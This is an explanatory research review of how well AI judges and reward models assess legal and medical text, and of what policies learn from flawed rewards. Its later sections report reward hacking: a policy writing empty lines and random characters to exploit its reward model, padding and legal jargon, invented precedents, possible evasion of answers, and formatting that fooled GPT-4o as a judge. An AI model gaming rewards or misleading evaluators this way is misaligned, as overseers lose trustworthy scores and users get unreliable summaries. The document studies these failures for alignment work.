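The National Appeal Chamber in Poland decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership have two hours to write a ruling on a set case. To pass, they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. In 2025, three language models took the exam under the same time limit, and the official examining committee marked their rulings. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, then had GPT-4o mark the same rulings, with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis of the case in its prompt.

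| Marks for | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee | Claude 4 Sonnet: GPT-4o | Bielik 11B: committee | Bielik 11B: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the ruling | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Language and style | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
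| Total | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

The two sets of marks are closest on language and furthest apart on law. The committee found that GPT-4.1 had cited irrelevant case law and addressed a legal problem that was not in the case. Even so, its ruling resembled a professional document. One examiner said that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the examiners admitted that it had fooled them at first.

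A reward model learns only from differences between responses, so high marks alone would not harm it. If the totals became preference labels, GPT-4o would agree with the committee on two of the three pairs, since both put Bielik, a small Polish model, last. They disagree about whether GPT-4.1 or Claude wrote the better ruling. More seriously, the committee's 29-point gap between GPT-4.1 and Bielik shrinks to three points in GPT-4o's marks. GPT-4o also gave 28 of the 30 marks for legal provisions to rulings that deserved none, so a ruling with perfect citations could earn only two more. Training on these marks would do almost nothing to teach a policy to cite the right articles.

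This evidence comes from three texts about one case, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The examiners also knew that language models had written the rulings, because secrecy rules prevented a blind comparison. They maintained that this knowledge had not affected their marks, since the rulings were so much worse than human ones.

In the same project, GPT-4o did far better on narrower questions. Karp and colleagues gave it 101 cases, some real and some from past exams, and asked yes-or-no questions about procedure, such as whether the appellant had acted through a representative. It was right 97.7% of the time on average. These questions have definite answers that usually appear in one place in the file, whereas deciding whether a ruling applies the right article to the facts requires legal judgement about the whole text.

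### Passages from human-rights cases

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tested legal judgement more directly, using the statements of facts from ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. A legal expert and two automatic methods each picked out the passages that seemed to explain the outcome, which gave 30 sets of passages. A second expert read only these passages and decided whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one. Three AI judges then answered the same questions.

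The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If an expert and a judge each call half of the sets sufficient, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on 70% of sets. If each calls only 20% sufficient, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same kappa means they agree on 81%. A weak judge can therefore have a high raw agreement rate when one verdict is much more common than the other.

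Llama 3.1 70B had the highest kappa, 0.40 on sufficiency (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). Its kappa for support was 0.29, with an interval that included zero. Gemma 2 27B did slightly worse than chance on both questions but improved when its prompt included examples of the expert's verdicts.

These results are weak evidence about current AI judges of contract summaries, because all three judges were open-weight models from an earlier generation and many of the machine-selected passages were meaningless fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on". One finding that does apply more widely is that the extraction method that scored best on two automatic measures of explanation quality failed both of the expert's tests in seven of the ten cases.

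### What medical answers leave out

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges detect when answers to patients' questions omit something important, as Summary B does. The answers were short and the judges had no long document to search, but detecting an omission required knowing what the answer should include.

One of the two datasets, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed what each answer omitted and how much harm the omission could cause. Answers with any omission rated more than mild, 34% of the total, counted as incomplete. The other dataset came from HealthBench, a large collection of health conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, but GPT-4.1 decided which criteria an answer met, so the labels are only partly clinical.

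The researchers paired three models with several scoring schemes and measured how well each combination separated complete answers from incomplete ones. They used AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.50. The results were 0.49–0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50–0.66 on HealthBench, excluding one set-up that the researchers considered circular because it scored answers the same way GPT-4.1 had produced the labels.

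AUC can be read as a labeller's accuracy on pairs. Training on labels that are right for 56% of pairs would lead a reward model to score complete answers only 0.24 higher, and even a slight preference for fluent or concise answers could outweigh that margin. This reading of AUC is only approximate, because the two answers in an AUC pair usually respond to different questions. A judge might do better when comparing two answers to the same question.

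More detailed instructions mostly changed how many answers the judges flagged. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 4% of the incomplete HealthBench answers with a simple three-point scale and 47% with worked examples in the prompt, and its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63. GPT-5 Mini also flagged more, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. A version of Llama with additional biomedical training did no better than the general one. With any of these judges, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

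The judges' reasons often differed from the clinicians' even when their verdicts matched. When both marked an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The AI judge instead flagged missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The judges had not detected the omission in 49–77% of the answers that they passed but clinicians had called incomplete. In 50–81% of the answers they wrongly flagged, they cited a gap that the clinicians did not consider essential.

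A preference label doesn't record reasons, so an AI labeller and a lawyer can disagree in this way even when their labels match. The AI labeller might choose Summary A over Summary B because it is more detailed, without having understood Schedule 4. That label would be correct and would pass a lawyer's check. But the same labeller would also prefer a summary with an irrelevant extra paragraph, and a reward model trained on its labels would learn to reward detail. A lawyer, by contrast, would no longer choose Summary A if the exception it describes were false.

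### An AI judge that outperformed the assessors

The strongest result in favour of AI judges comes from a study in which the human assessors performed badly. In *BriefMe*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) collected briefs to the United States Supreme Court, the documents in which lawyers set out their arguments. Each section's heading states its argument in a sentence or so. Language models wrote a heading from the text of a section, or supplied one missing from a table of contents. OpenAI's o3-mini rated the headings from 1 to 5, using instructions based on published guides to legal writing.

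Woo and colleagues had planned to check these ratings against a consensus of legal experts, but the experts they recruited often disagreed, and some gave reasons so generic that the researchers suspected them of using AI tools. Instead, one of the paper's authors, who had a suitable background, scored the ratings for fairness from 1 (unfair) to 5 (completely fair). The researchers shuffled the ratings and paraphrased the reasons to hide who had written them. On headings written from a section, o3-mini's ratings averaged 4.6, while individual assessors' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. On missing headings, o3-mini averaged 4.9 and the assessors 3.1 to 4.3.

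This matters to anyone buying expert labels, because a lawyer who is paid by the item and reads carelessly may produce worse labels than a language model. A project that treated those labels as the standard would count the lawyer's mistakes as the model's errors. However, the evidence for preferring the AI judge is weak, since it comes from a single reviewer on the research team. The reviewer also saw the reasons for each rating, and o3-mini may simply have written more persuasive ones. The Polish examiners' first impression of GPT-4.1's ruling shows that fluent legal prose can mislead.

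On briefs filed from February 2025 onwards, o3-mini also rated GPT-4o's headings higher than the lawyers', with averages of 4.3 and 3.5. GPT-4o's headings may have been better, since even a good advocate may not put much effort into them, or o3-mini may be biased towards the style of another OpenAI model. The reviewing author read 105 of the models' headings and found it hard to say that those rated 4 were worse than those rated 5, but both groups were clearly better than those rated 3 or below. A developer turning such ratings into preference labels would do well to discard pairs in which one heading is rated 4 and the other 5.

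A heading is also easy to check, because the judge reads the section and has only one sentence to assess. The task is more like judging a summary of a Reddit post than a summary of a sixty-page contract.

### When experts disagree with one another

Disagreement between an AI judge and an expert is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts disagree. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both on one question. The researchers had language models act out the mediation of Chinese civil disputes and asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to rate the results. Three legal experts rated 50 cases on each of three measures. Kappa between the model's ratings and the experts' majority vote was 0.67 for the risk that the dispute would end in court, 0.52 for how far the parties had reached consensus, and 0.36 for their satisfaction.

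On satisfaction, the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.34. They had no common standard for DeepSeek-V3 to match, so its low score is not good evidence that it judged badly. The score also doesn't show that the model judged as well as an expert, because a majority vote cancels some individual errors and is easier to agree with than one expert.

Expert disagreement limits the score that even a perfect judge can achieve. Suppose that each pair of summaries has one right answer, that every lawyer finds it with probability a, and that lawyers make their mistakes independently. Two lawyers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

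agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate lawyers make mistakes independently and agree on 80% of pairs, each is right about 89% of the time. A judge that is always right would therefore match one lawyer's labels only about 89% of the time, and a judge that matched 95% would have to repeat some of that lawyer's mistakes. If the lawyers agree on only 70% of pairs, the always-right judge would match one lawyer's labels about 82% of the time. If the lawyers tend to make the same mistakes, each is right less often than these estimates.

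Many disagreements between lawyers have no right answer. One lawyer may want a summary to include every exception, while another may want only those a client is likely to need. If 60% of lawyers prefer the fuller summary, a reward model trained on labels from many lawyers would score it higher by a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An AI labeller that always sides with the majority would produce unanimous labels, and training on them would keep widening the margin even though 40% of lawyers prefer the shorter summary.

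Optimisation can have a similar effect even when the labels reflect the split among lawyers. With a margin of 0.41 and β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the fuller summary by about 58. A policy that started out writing both kinds equally often would write the fuller one 98% of the time, although four in ten lawyers prefer the other. Whether this matters depends on the use. A law firm might reasonably want one house style, but the firm, rather than the labeller, should choose it.

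A developer needs at least two independent expert labels on a sample of pairs before a labeller's agreement rate is very informative. If the experts disagree over taste, the developer needs to make a policy decision, but if one of them missed a clause, the document needs a more careful reading. Averaging the votes treats both kinds of disagreement the same way, so if seven in ten lawyers overlook a decisive clause in a contract schedule, the majority label will be wrong.

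### How LegalRewardBench selects its pairs

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 reward models and AI judges on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks. Its five levels are knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (such as extracting a timeline or summarising a long document), analysis (such as identifying the disputed issues in a case), decision (such as predicting a sentence) and writing (drafting documents such as indictments and defence pleadings).

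The drafting tasks come closest to long specialist documents. Their prompts average 6,356 in length, compared with 1,395 across the whole benchmark (the paper does not give a unit). But the prompts are still much shorter than the supply contract, and the drafts average under 1,000.

About 30 language models wrote the responses. For each task, annotators with legal training wrote a rubric based on a reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the responses from 0 to 100 against the rubric, except on three tasks that a simple rule could score. In a sentence-prediction task, for example, a response lost one point for every month its prediction was off. The researchers then paired responses whose scores differed by at least 10%, with the better one in the top half. The three rule-scored tasks supplied 182 of the pairs, and the other 1,149 were based on Gemini's scores.

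Five master's students in law then compared the responses in each pair, which took 560 hours in total. The researchers kept only the pairs where the student and the AI scorer preferred the same response. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it removes every case where the student disagreed with the AI scorer. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often AI labels on legal text are wrong, or on what kinds of legal text.

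Labeller 2 in the contract example, for instance, is usually wrong about buried exceptions. If lawyers checked its labels and discarded the wrong ones, buried exceptions would fall from 30% of the pairs to 12.5%, and Labeller 2 would score 100% on a benchmark built from the labels that remained.

Other judges would also benefit if they made some of the same mistakes. In the earlier example of correlated errors, a labeller and a judge were each wrong on 8% of pairs, and the judge repeated about 60% of the labeller's errors. Removing the pairs the labeller got wrong lowers the judge's measured error rate to 3.5%, less than half its real rate.

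Huang and colleagues do not report how many pairs they discarded. In a separate double-blind check on 5% of the pairs, human verdicts matched the automatic ones 79.9% of the time counting ties and 86.1% excluding them. If the students had agreed with the scorer at similar rates in the main round, they would have rejected between one pair in seven and one in five. Some of the rejected pairs would have involved errors by Gemini and others close calls or mistakes by the students, but all would have been useful for studying drift.

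The students did not always work independently of AI either. On drafting tasks, they could read Gemini's reasons for its scores, because the material was too long to compare easily. They could also use a language model to help analyse a long task, but not the responses. In the double-blind check, agreement between humans was 96.2% on drafting and 64.7% on analysis. Drafts may be easier to compare, but reading the same reasons from Gemini would also raise agreement, if the students in the check had access to them. A student who starts from Gemini's reasons is also less likely to notice what Gemini overlooked.

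### Scores by level and type of model

The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models. Random guessing would score 50. Generative models judged every pair in both orders.

| Model | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Drafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.83 | 81.36 | 87.00 | 87.50 | 82.66 | 86.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.97 | 78.73 | 88.06 | 72.97 | 81.85 | 83.66 |
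| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (classifier) | 77.12 | 70.61 | 84.08 | 79.73 | 72.58 | 78.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.47 | 68.86 | 79.97 | 76.86 | 70.56 | 75.69 |
| LegalOne-8B (trained for law) | 83.50 | 65.79 | 80.11 | 73.82 | 54.84 | 74.68 |
| GPT-4o | 73.53 | 69.74 | 79.18 | 76.18 | 68.55 | 74.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B (classifier) | 65.69 | 71.49 | 77.19 | 71.62 | 66.94 | 71.37 |

Most models do worst on understanding and drafting, the two levels with the longest prompts. With only 124 drafting pairs, the standard error is three to five points, so the difference between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on drafting is not meaningful. LegalOne's 54.84% on drafting is about one standard error above guessing. It scores seven points higher than the general model of the same size on knowledge of Chinese law, but 16 points lower on telling a good draft from a bad one. Skill at answering legal questions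 is evidently not enough to make a model a good labeller.

Huang and colleagues conclude that large general models are currently the safest choice and that reward models fine-tuned on general preferences transfer poorly to law. The scores support the first conclusion well. The second is less clear because the fine-tuned models are all small. The Skywork classifier based on Qwen3-8B scores 2.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B, and one based on Llama 3.1 8B beats its starting model by a similar amount. General preference training seems to have helped a little with legal text, but much less than using a larger and newer model would.

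Rankings from general tests are still a poor guide. The three-billion-parameter Skywork classifier, which came first on Long-form RewardBench, is 27th of 38 here.

The researchers also tested whether reward models that score higher on LegalRewardBench are more useful. Qwen3-4B wrote four responses to each of 100 tasks from two other legal tests, and ten reward models each picked the response they judged best. The models' ranking on LegalRewardBench almost exactly matched their ranking by the quality of their picks, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the gains were small. The best picker, Claude Opus 4.5, raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, and the worst lowered it slightly.

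Picking one response out of four is also very mild optimisation. It moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.64, a small fraction of what the summarisation policies of 2020 reached. A reward model that badly overrates a few kinds of response could pass this test and still fail in reinforcement learning, where training runs long enough for the policy to learn to produce them.

### Reference answers help, except on some drafts

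Every task in LegalRewardBench comes with a reference answer. When Huang and colleagues added it to the judges' prompts, all five judges they tested became more accurate overall.

| Judge | Overall, without reference | Overall, with reference | Drafting, without reference | Drafting, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85 | 91.81 | 82.66 | 85.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.54 | 88.73 | 77.42 | 83.47 |
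| Qwen3-14B | 77.84 | 86.14 | 75.40 | 78.23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.65 | 83.43 | 71.77 | 66.53 |
| GPT-4o | 74.61 | 79.30 | 68.55 | 65.32 |

The gains are largest on tasks with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 improved by 15 points on decision tasks. A statute has one correct wording and a real case ended in one particular sentence, so an AI judge can compare each response with the reference. Two good defence pleadings may differ in their arguments and in how they order them. A judge that looks for similarity to the reference would penalise a good draft for being different, which may be why Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4o got worse. With 124 pairs, drops of three to five points could also be due to chance.

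Part of the overall gain may come from how the benchmark was made. The annotators based their rubrics on the reference answers, which the automatic scorer could also use. A judge with the same reference has some of the information that produced the labels, so it would agree with the labels more often even if the reference were flawed.

Rubrics that the judges wrote themselves did not work as well as those written by people with legal training. They barely changed GPT-5.2's score and lowered Kimi K2.5's by nearly nine points overall, and from 71.77% to 53.23% on drafting. Huang and colleagues suggest that the judges' rubrics rely on general qualities such as clarity and completeness, while those written by people with legal training list the specific points of law.

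For the supply contract, a reference answer would be a lawyer's own summary, including the recall exception. The lawyer would have to read all sixty pages to write it, but it could then be used to judge every pair of summaries of that contract, which is much cheaper than having a lawyer compare each pair. However, every label for the contract would depend on that one reading. If the lawyer missed an exception, it would count against any summary that included it.

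### Training a reward model on legal labels

Huang and colleagues also tried to train legal reward models from AI labels. They collected legal questions with authoritative answers, had two models write six responses to each, and gave GPT-5.2 the authoritative answer when asking it to score the responses. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each question formed a preference pair. This produced about 39,000 pairs, 33,000 from legal exams and 6,000 from the existing LegalDelta set. They trained classifiers and generative reward models on these pairs, starting from two small language models.

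| Method | Qwen3-8B: overall | Qwen3-8B: drafting | Qwen2.5-7B: overall | Qwen2.5-7B: drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.69 | 70.56 | 65.78 | 69.76 |
| No training, reference in the prompt | 82.26 | 69.01 | 71.11 | 69.35 |
| Classifier, 6,000 pairs | 68.44 | 67.74 | 73.03 | 62.90 |
| Classifier, 39,000 pairs | 72.95 | 66.13 | 72.58 | 70.97 |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.15 | 69.76 | 63.82 | 58.06 |
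| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 78.96 | 75.40 | 70.81 | 65.32 |

The older and weaker Qwen2.5-7B gained up to seven points overall, while Qwen3-8B gained at most three and got worse when trained as a classifier. On drafting, five of the eight trained models scored more than one point lower than before training. The training data may partly explain this, since exam questions have short, definite answers and offer little practice in comparing long drafts.

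The labels were probably accurate, because GPT-5.2 is right on 88.73% of the benchmark's pairs when it has a reference, and the best and worst of six responses should be easier to tell apart than most of those pairs. But the trained reward models had to score responses without a reference, and the best of them reached 78.96%, close to GPT-5.2's 80.54% without one. A reference can correct the labels without teaching the reward model to find the same information on its own. A reward model trained on contract summaries would have the same problem if its labeller had relied on a lawyer's notes about Schedule 4. It could learn that summaries mentioning recall costs tend to be preferred, but on a new contract it would still have to find the exception in the text.

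## What models learn from flawed rewards on specialist text, 2025–2026

In a few experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained policies on legal text with rewards that were flawed in different ways. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, never trained a policy against their legal reward models.

### Summaries of Icelandic court rulings

The Supreme Court of Iceland publishes its rulings with summaries written by lawyers. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) used these rulings and summaries to train two small models. GPT-SW3 has 1.3 billion parameters and had been trained mainly on Nordic languages, while Llama 2 has seven billion and had been trained mostly on English. Both models were first trained further on the text of rulings, then trained to imitate the lawyers' summaries, and finally given preference training.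 About two thirds of the rulings were too long for the models' context windows. The researchers used these only in the first stage, so neither the summary training nor the final evaluation covered the longest documents.

The researchers call their reinforcement learning RLHF, but they do not describe any person or AI labeller comparing two summaries. They report only that the model with the best ROUGE score wrote summaries for the preference pairs. An earlier master's thesis, Harðarson's *Aligning language models to professional domains using preference training* (2024), suggests that they probably paired the model's summaries with human-written ones and assumed the human-written ones were better, as the thesis did.

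The later study's labels were nearly all correct if it used the same method as the earlier one. An attorney scored summaries for legal accuracy from 1 to 5, and the court's own averaged 4.8, while the best model's averaged 2.68. Yet the policy quickly learned to exploit the reward model by writing empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings. Its rewards and its KL divergence from the starting model both rose sharply.

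A reward model can fit such pairs by using any consistent difference between a lawyer's writing and a small model's. The pairs presumably contained no pages of empty lines, so training didn't teach the reward model to score such pages low. The training set also had only 2,013 summarised rulings, and Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Good labels were therefore not enough to prevent drift, and an AI labeller's mistakes would have added to it.

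Harðarson and colleagues stabilised training by rescaling the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start. Rescaling does not change which text scores higher, so if empty lines outscored a real summary before, they still did afterwards. It does change the balance between the reward and a KL penalty. If σ is the standard deviation of the original rewards, then

r/σ − β × KL = (1/σ) × (r − βσ × KL)

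Dividing the reward by σ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by σ. If the original rewards had a standard deviation of 5, the penalty became five times as strong, which made it harder for the policy to move towards empty lines. The results are consistent with this explanation: training progressed slowly, and the attorney scored the resulting summaries almost the same as the starting model's.

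The attorney ranked and scored five models' summaries of 25 rulings. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, covers all 300 test rulings.

| Model and training | ROUGE-1 | Average rank (1 is best) | Legal accuracy (1–5) | Quality of Icelandic (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, imitation only | 0.283 | 2.36 | 2.68 | 4.04 |
| GPT-SW3, reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 2.20 | 2.56 | 3.96 |
| GPT-SW3, DPO | 0.338 | 3.68 | 1.96 | 3.24 |
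| Llama 2, imitation only | 0.306 | 3.52 | 2.04 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.314 | 3.24 | 2.52 | 2.88 |

The GPT-SW3 model trained with DPO had the highest ROUGE score and the worst average rank. Its ROUGE score was high partly because the researchers tried several training lengths and used ROUGE to choose among them. In legal accuracy, it was the only model to earn full marks on any summary, but it often scored 1 or 2, which the researchers say may have been caused by overfitting.

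Harðarson and colleagues state in their abstract that preference training improved legal accuracy, but their conclusion describes the improvement as inconsistent. Llama 2 gained 0.48 points with DPO, while GPT-SW3 lost 0.72 points with DPO and 0.12 with reinforcement learning. The 0.12-point loss amounts to only three points in total over 25 rulings.

Most of these judgements come from one attorney. Two other experts ranked the summaries of five rulings and put the imitation-only Llama 2 last, with the DPO-trained GPT-SW3 just above it. They agreed with the attorney that DPO had made GPT-SW3 worse, so that finding is more secure than the attorney's placing of the model last.

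The attorney also found that the models usually identified the subject and the decision but often missed key arguments and statutes that influenced the outcome. In one summary, a claimant asked the court to dismiss his own claim. These comments cover all the models, including those without preference training, so they do not show that the reward caused the errors.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

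Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, created a flawed reward on purpose. Their formula scores an answer to a legal question by its number of citations c, legal terms l and words w:

reward = 1.0 × z(c) + 0.7 × z(l) + 0.3 × z(w)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is above or below the untrained model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. The reward is hand-made, gives no credit for correctness, and involves no preference labels, reward model or AI judge. The experiment therefore shows what happens if a reward measures only legal style, but not how often AI labellers produce such a reward.

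Sahoo and Shenk trained the policy, Qwen3-8B, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Prompts had at most 512 tokens and responses at most 256. They instructed the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and counted a response without such a line as wrong. They then tested the model on 320 other questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
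|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average number of legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. The trained model answered 10.9% of the questions, and at its original accuracy of 55.6% it would have been right on 6.1% of all questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered appeared to improve, but this is uncertain because it gave only about 35 answers (95% confidence interval 49% to 79%). On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model answered only five.

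Length had the smallest weight in the formula but changed the most relative to its usual variation. This may be partly because training compared eight responses to the same question with one another. Citations were rare at first, while the eight responses almost always differed in length, so the policy could start learning to write longer answers immediately.

The same could happen with contract summaries. Suppose the reward model gives a large reward for mentioning the recall exception and a small one for length. If none of the eight sampled summaries mentions the exception, none earns the larger reward, and training favours the longest. A reward model with sensible weights can therefore still encourage padding if the policy rarely produces what earns the most reward.

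### Learned evasion or a cut-off answer?

The answers may be missing because the model learned to avoid committing itself, or because it learned to write at length and reached the 256-token limit before the final line. Average response length during training rose from 136 tokens near the start to 250 in the second half. In the last logged batch it was 256, so every response had reached the limit.

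The formula encouraged this because the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, or roughly 410 tokens at the trained model's ratio of words to tokens. The limit was 256 tokens, and the instructions put the answer last, where truncation would remove it.

Sahoo and Shenk leave both explanations open and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. If the missing answers then appeared, truncation would be the cause. The workshop abstract of *Better Call Reward* is less cautious and presents the failure as strategic, stating that the model learned that long non-answers score higher than short correct ones.

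To support the strategic reading, Sahoo and Shenk offer a proposition that never answering is the optimal response to the reward. They assume that a response's citations, legal terms and length do not depend on whether it commits to an answer. Under this assumption, policies with the same average features score equally, so always answering is just as optimal as never answering, and the proposition does not show that the reward favors evasion.

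The claimed strict advantage for evasion is only over policies that sometimes give short answers, such as a bare "Answer: Yes". This comparison no longer meets the assumption, because the committed answers are now shorter than the others. It also really compares lengths, since a bare "I cannot say" would score just as badly.

When there is room, the formula gives a slightly higher reward for including an answer. The maximum of 308 words is three standard deviations above the baseline average of 108, so one standard deviation is about 67 words. Adding the two words "Answer: Yes" raises the reward by 0.3 × 2/67, or about 0.009. At the token limit this advantage disappears, because the answer takes space that the model could use for other words, including higher-scoring legal terms and citations. The proposition and the training logs together therefore fit truncation better than a learned habit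 of evasion, although evasion remains possible.

Truncation could harm someone relying on a contract summary as much as evasion could. A summariser that learns to fill its token limit and follows the order of the contract would describe the early clauses at length and run out of space before Schedule 4. It would then omit the recall exception in that schedule, even though it had not learned to hide it.

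### Training on long Indian judgments

The questions in that experiment fit on a page, but in *ReGal*, Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) used Indian Supreme Court judgments averaging about 4,500 tokens, with some above 100,000. They trained Llama 2 to predict and explain case outcomes and, separately, to summarise judgments. They call the method RLAIF, but no AI labeller compared responses. For predictions, a small legal language model classified the verdict as correct or incorrect, giving a reward of 1 or 0. For summaries, the reward measured word overlap and rough similarity of meaning with summaries written by legal experts.

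Reinforcement learning made the summaries worse even on ROUGE-1, a measure close to the reward. The score fell from 0.44 after supervised training to 0.41, while the model without any legal fine-tuning scored 0.47. A policy that exploited a word-overlap reward should have gained on ROUGE, so the drop looks more like a failure to optimise the reward than over-optimisation. Nigam and colleagues also limited outputs to 500 tokens, although the experts' summaries averaged 843 words.

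The reward depended only on the verdict, so an explanation with invented reasons received the same reward as a sound one if both led to the same outcome. Nigam and colleagues found fluent explanations with fabricated precedents, made-up legal principles and facts absent from the case. One claimed that the court had upheld the appellant's right to privacy, which was not part of the original judgment.

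Nigam and colleagues attribute some of the trained model's inventions, which include made-up precedents, to over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. They report that the inventions became more frequent but give no counts. Inventions were also common when the input facts were sparse or ambiguous. No lawyer scored the outputs, and the automatic scores for the same task differ between the paper's two results tables. The examples show that the model sometimes invented precedents, but not how much of this the reward caused.

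### When an AI judge supplies the reward

None of the three legal experiments above used an AI judge during training. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case with short general-knowledge questions. A trained model appeared to improve greatly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, when GPT-4o judged its answers, but only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to add headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context:", and GPT-4o tended to accept wrong answers in this format.

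The behaviour never reappeared after the researchers switched to a simpler judge for training on question answering. This is a single case, and the new judge may have removed the incentive for the formatting. Still, it is direct evidence that a policy can learn a style that misleads an AI judge even when the correct answer is short and known. Judging contract summaries is harder because there is no one-line answer to compare them with.

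Rewards from AI judges can also improve a model's performance. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Gemma-3-27B scored Gemma-3-4B's legal reasoning against a rubric during training. The smaller model's test score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the larger model's 4.82. When training rewarded only the correct final decision, the score rose to 4.31.

The rubric reward also led to more accurate predictions of the court's final order than the reward for the final decision alone. A court order is a more definite standard than the quality of an argument. The improvement persisted when different models served as judges for training and testing, so it does not depend on one judge's preferences. However, AI judges still produced the scores, and they may share errors. Even so, the result suggests that AI-judged rewards on legal text do not always lead to empty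 legal style.

None of these experiments trained a policy on AI preference labels for long specialist documents and had experts evaluate the result. The Icelandic study had expert evaluation but excluded the longest rulings and apparently used no AI labels. The Indian study used long judgments but had neither AI preference labels nor expert scores. All the specialist experiments covered here concern law, so a suitable study of clinical documents may exist.

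### Failures observed in training and failures inferred from scores

A judge's scoring errors do not always change the policy's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that training can reinforce text that the judge overrates only if the policy already produces it often enough. The table therefore separates behaviour that researchers observed after training from behaviour that the scoring errors only make likely.

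| Failure | Observed after training | Inferred from scoring errors |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Longer answers to short legal questions; near-repetition in long general writing | AI judges and reward models that favour length |
| Imitation of professional style | More legal terms in short answers; showy vocabulary in long general writing | High marks from GPT-4o for polished but legally poor rulings |
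| Unsupported citations | Invented precedents in Indian cases; more citations, not checked against a database, in short answers | High marks from GPT-4o for rulings with the wrong legal provisions |
| Omission of buried qualifications | No clear case caused by the reward | AI judges that miss omissions; labels and scores that favour shorter answers |
| Avoidance of commitment | Missing answers to short legal questions, possibly because of truncation | Labels that prefer a refusal when the source lacks evidence |

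The evidence is strongest for padding and professional style, though most of it comes from hand-made rewards or, as with LongWriter-Zero, from general writing. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure feature-level exploitation, in which the policy produces more of whatever visible features correlate with high scores.

Sahoo and Shenk found that the model cited more cases after training, but the share of false citations is unknown because they did not look the names up in a case database. The trained model's responses to 84 questions contained 12 case names. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, which suggests a memorised phrase, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. But the extraction program kept only one word of each party's name, so "Shoe v. Washington" was probably a correct reference to *International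 Shoe v. Washington*.

A flawed reward can also teach a model to answer when it should abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained with rewards for correct answers abstained less well than their base models. If a correct answer earns 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while abstaining has an expected reward of 0. A contract summariser trained this way would state a recall rule even when it had not found one. Whether a model evades or guesses therefore depends on the rewards assigned to missing and wrong answers.

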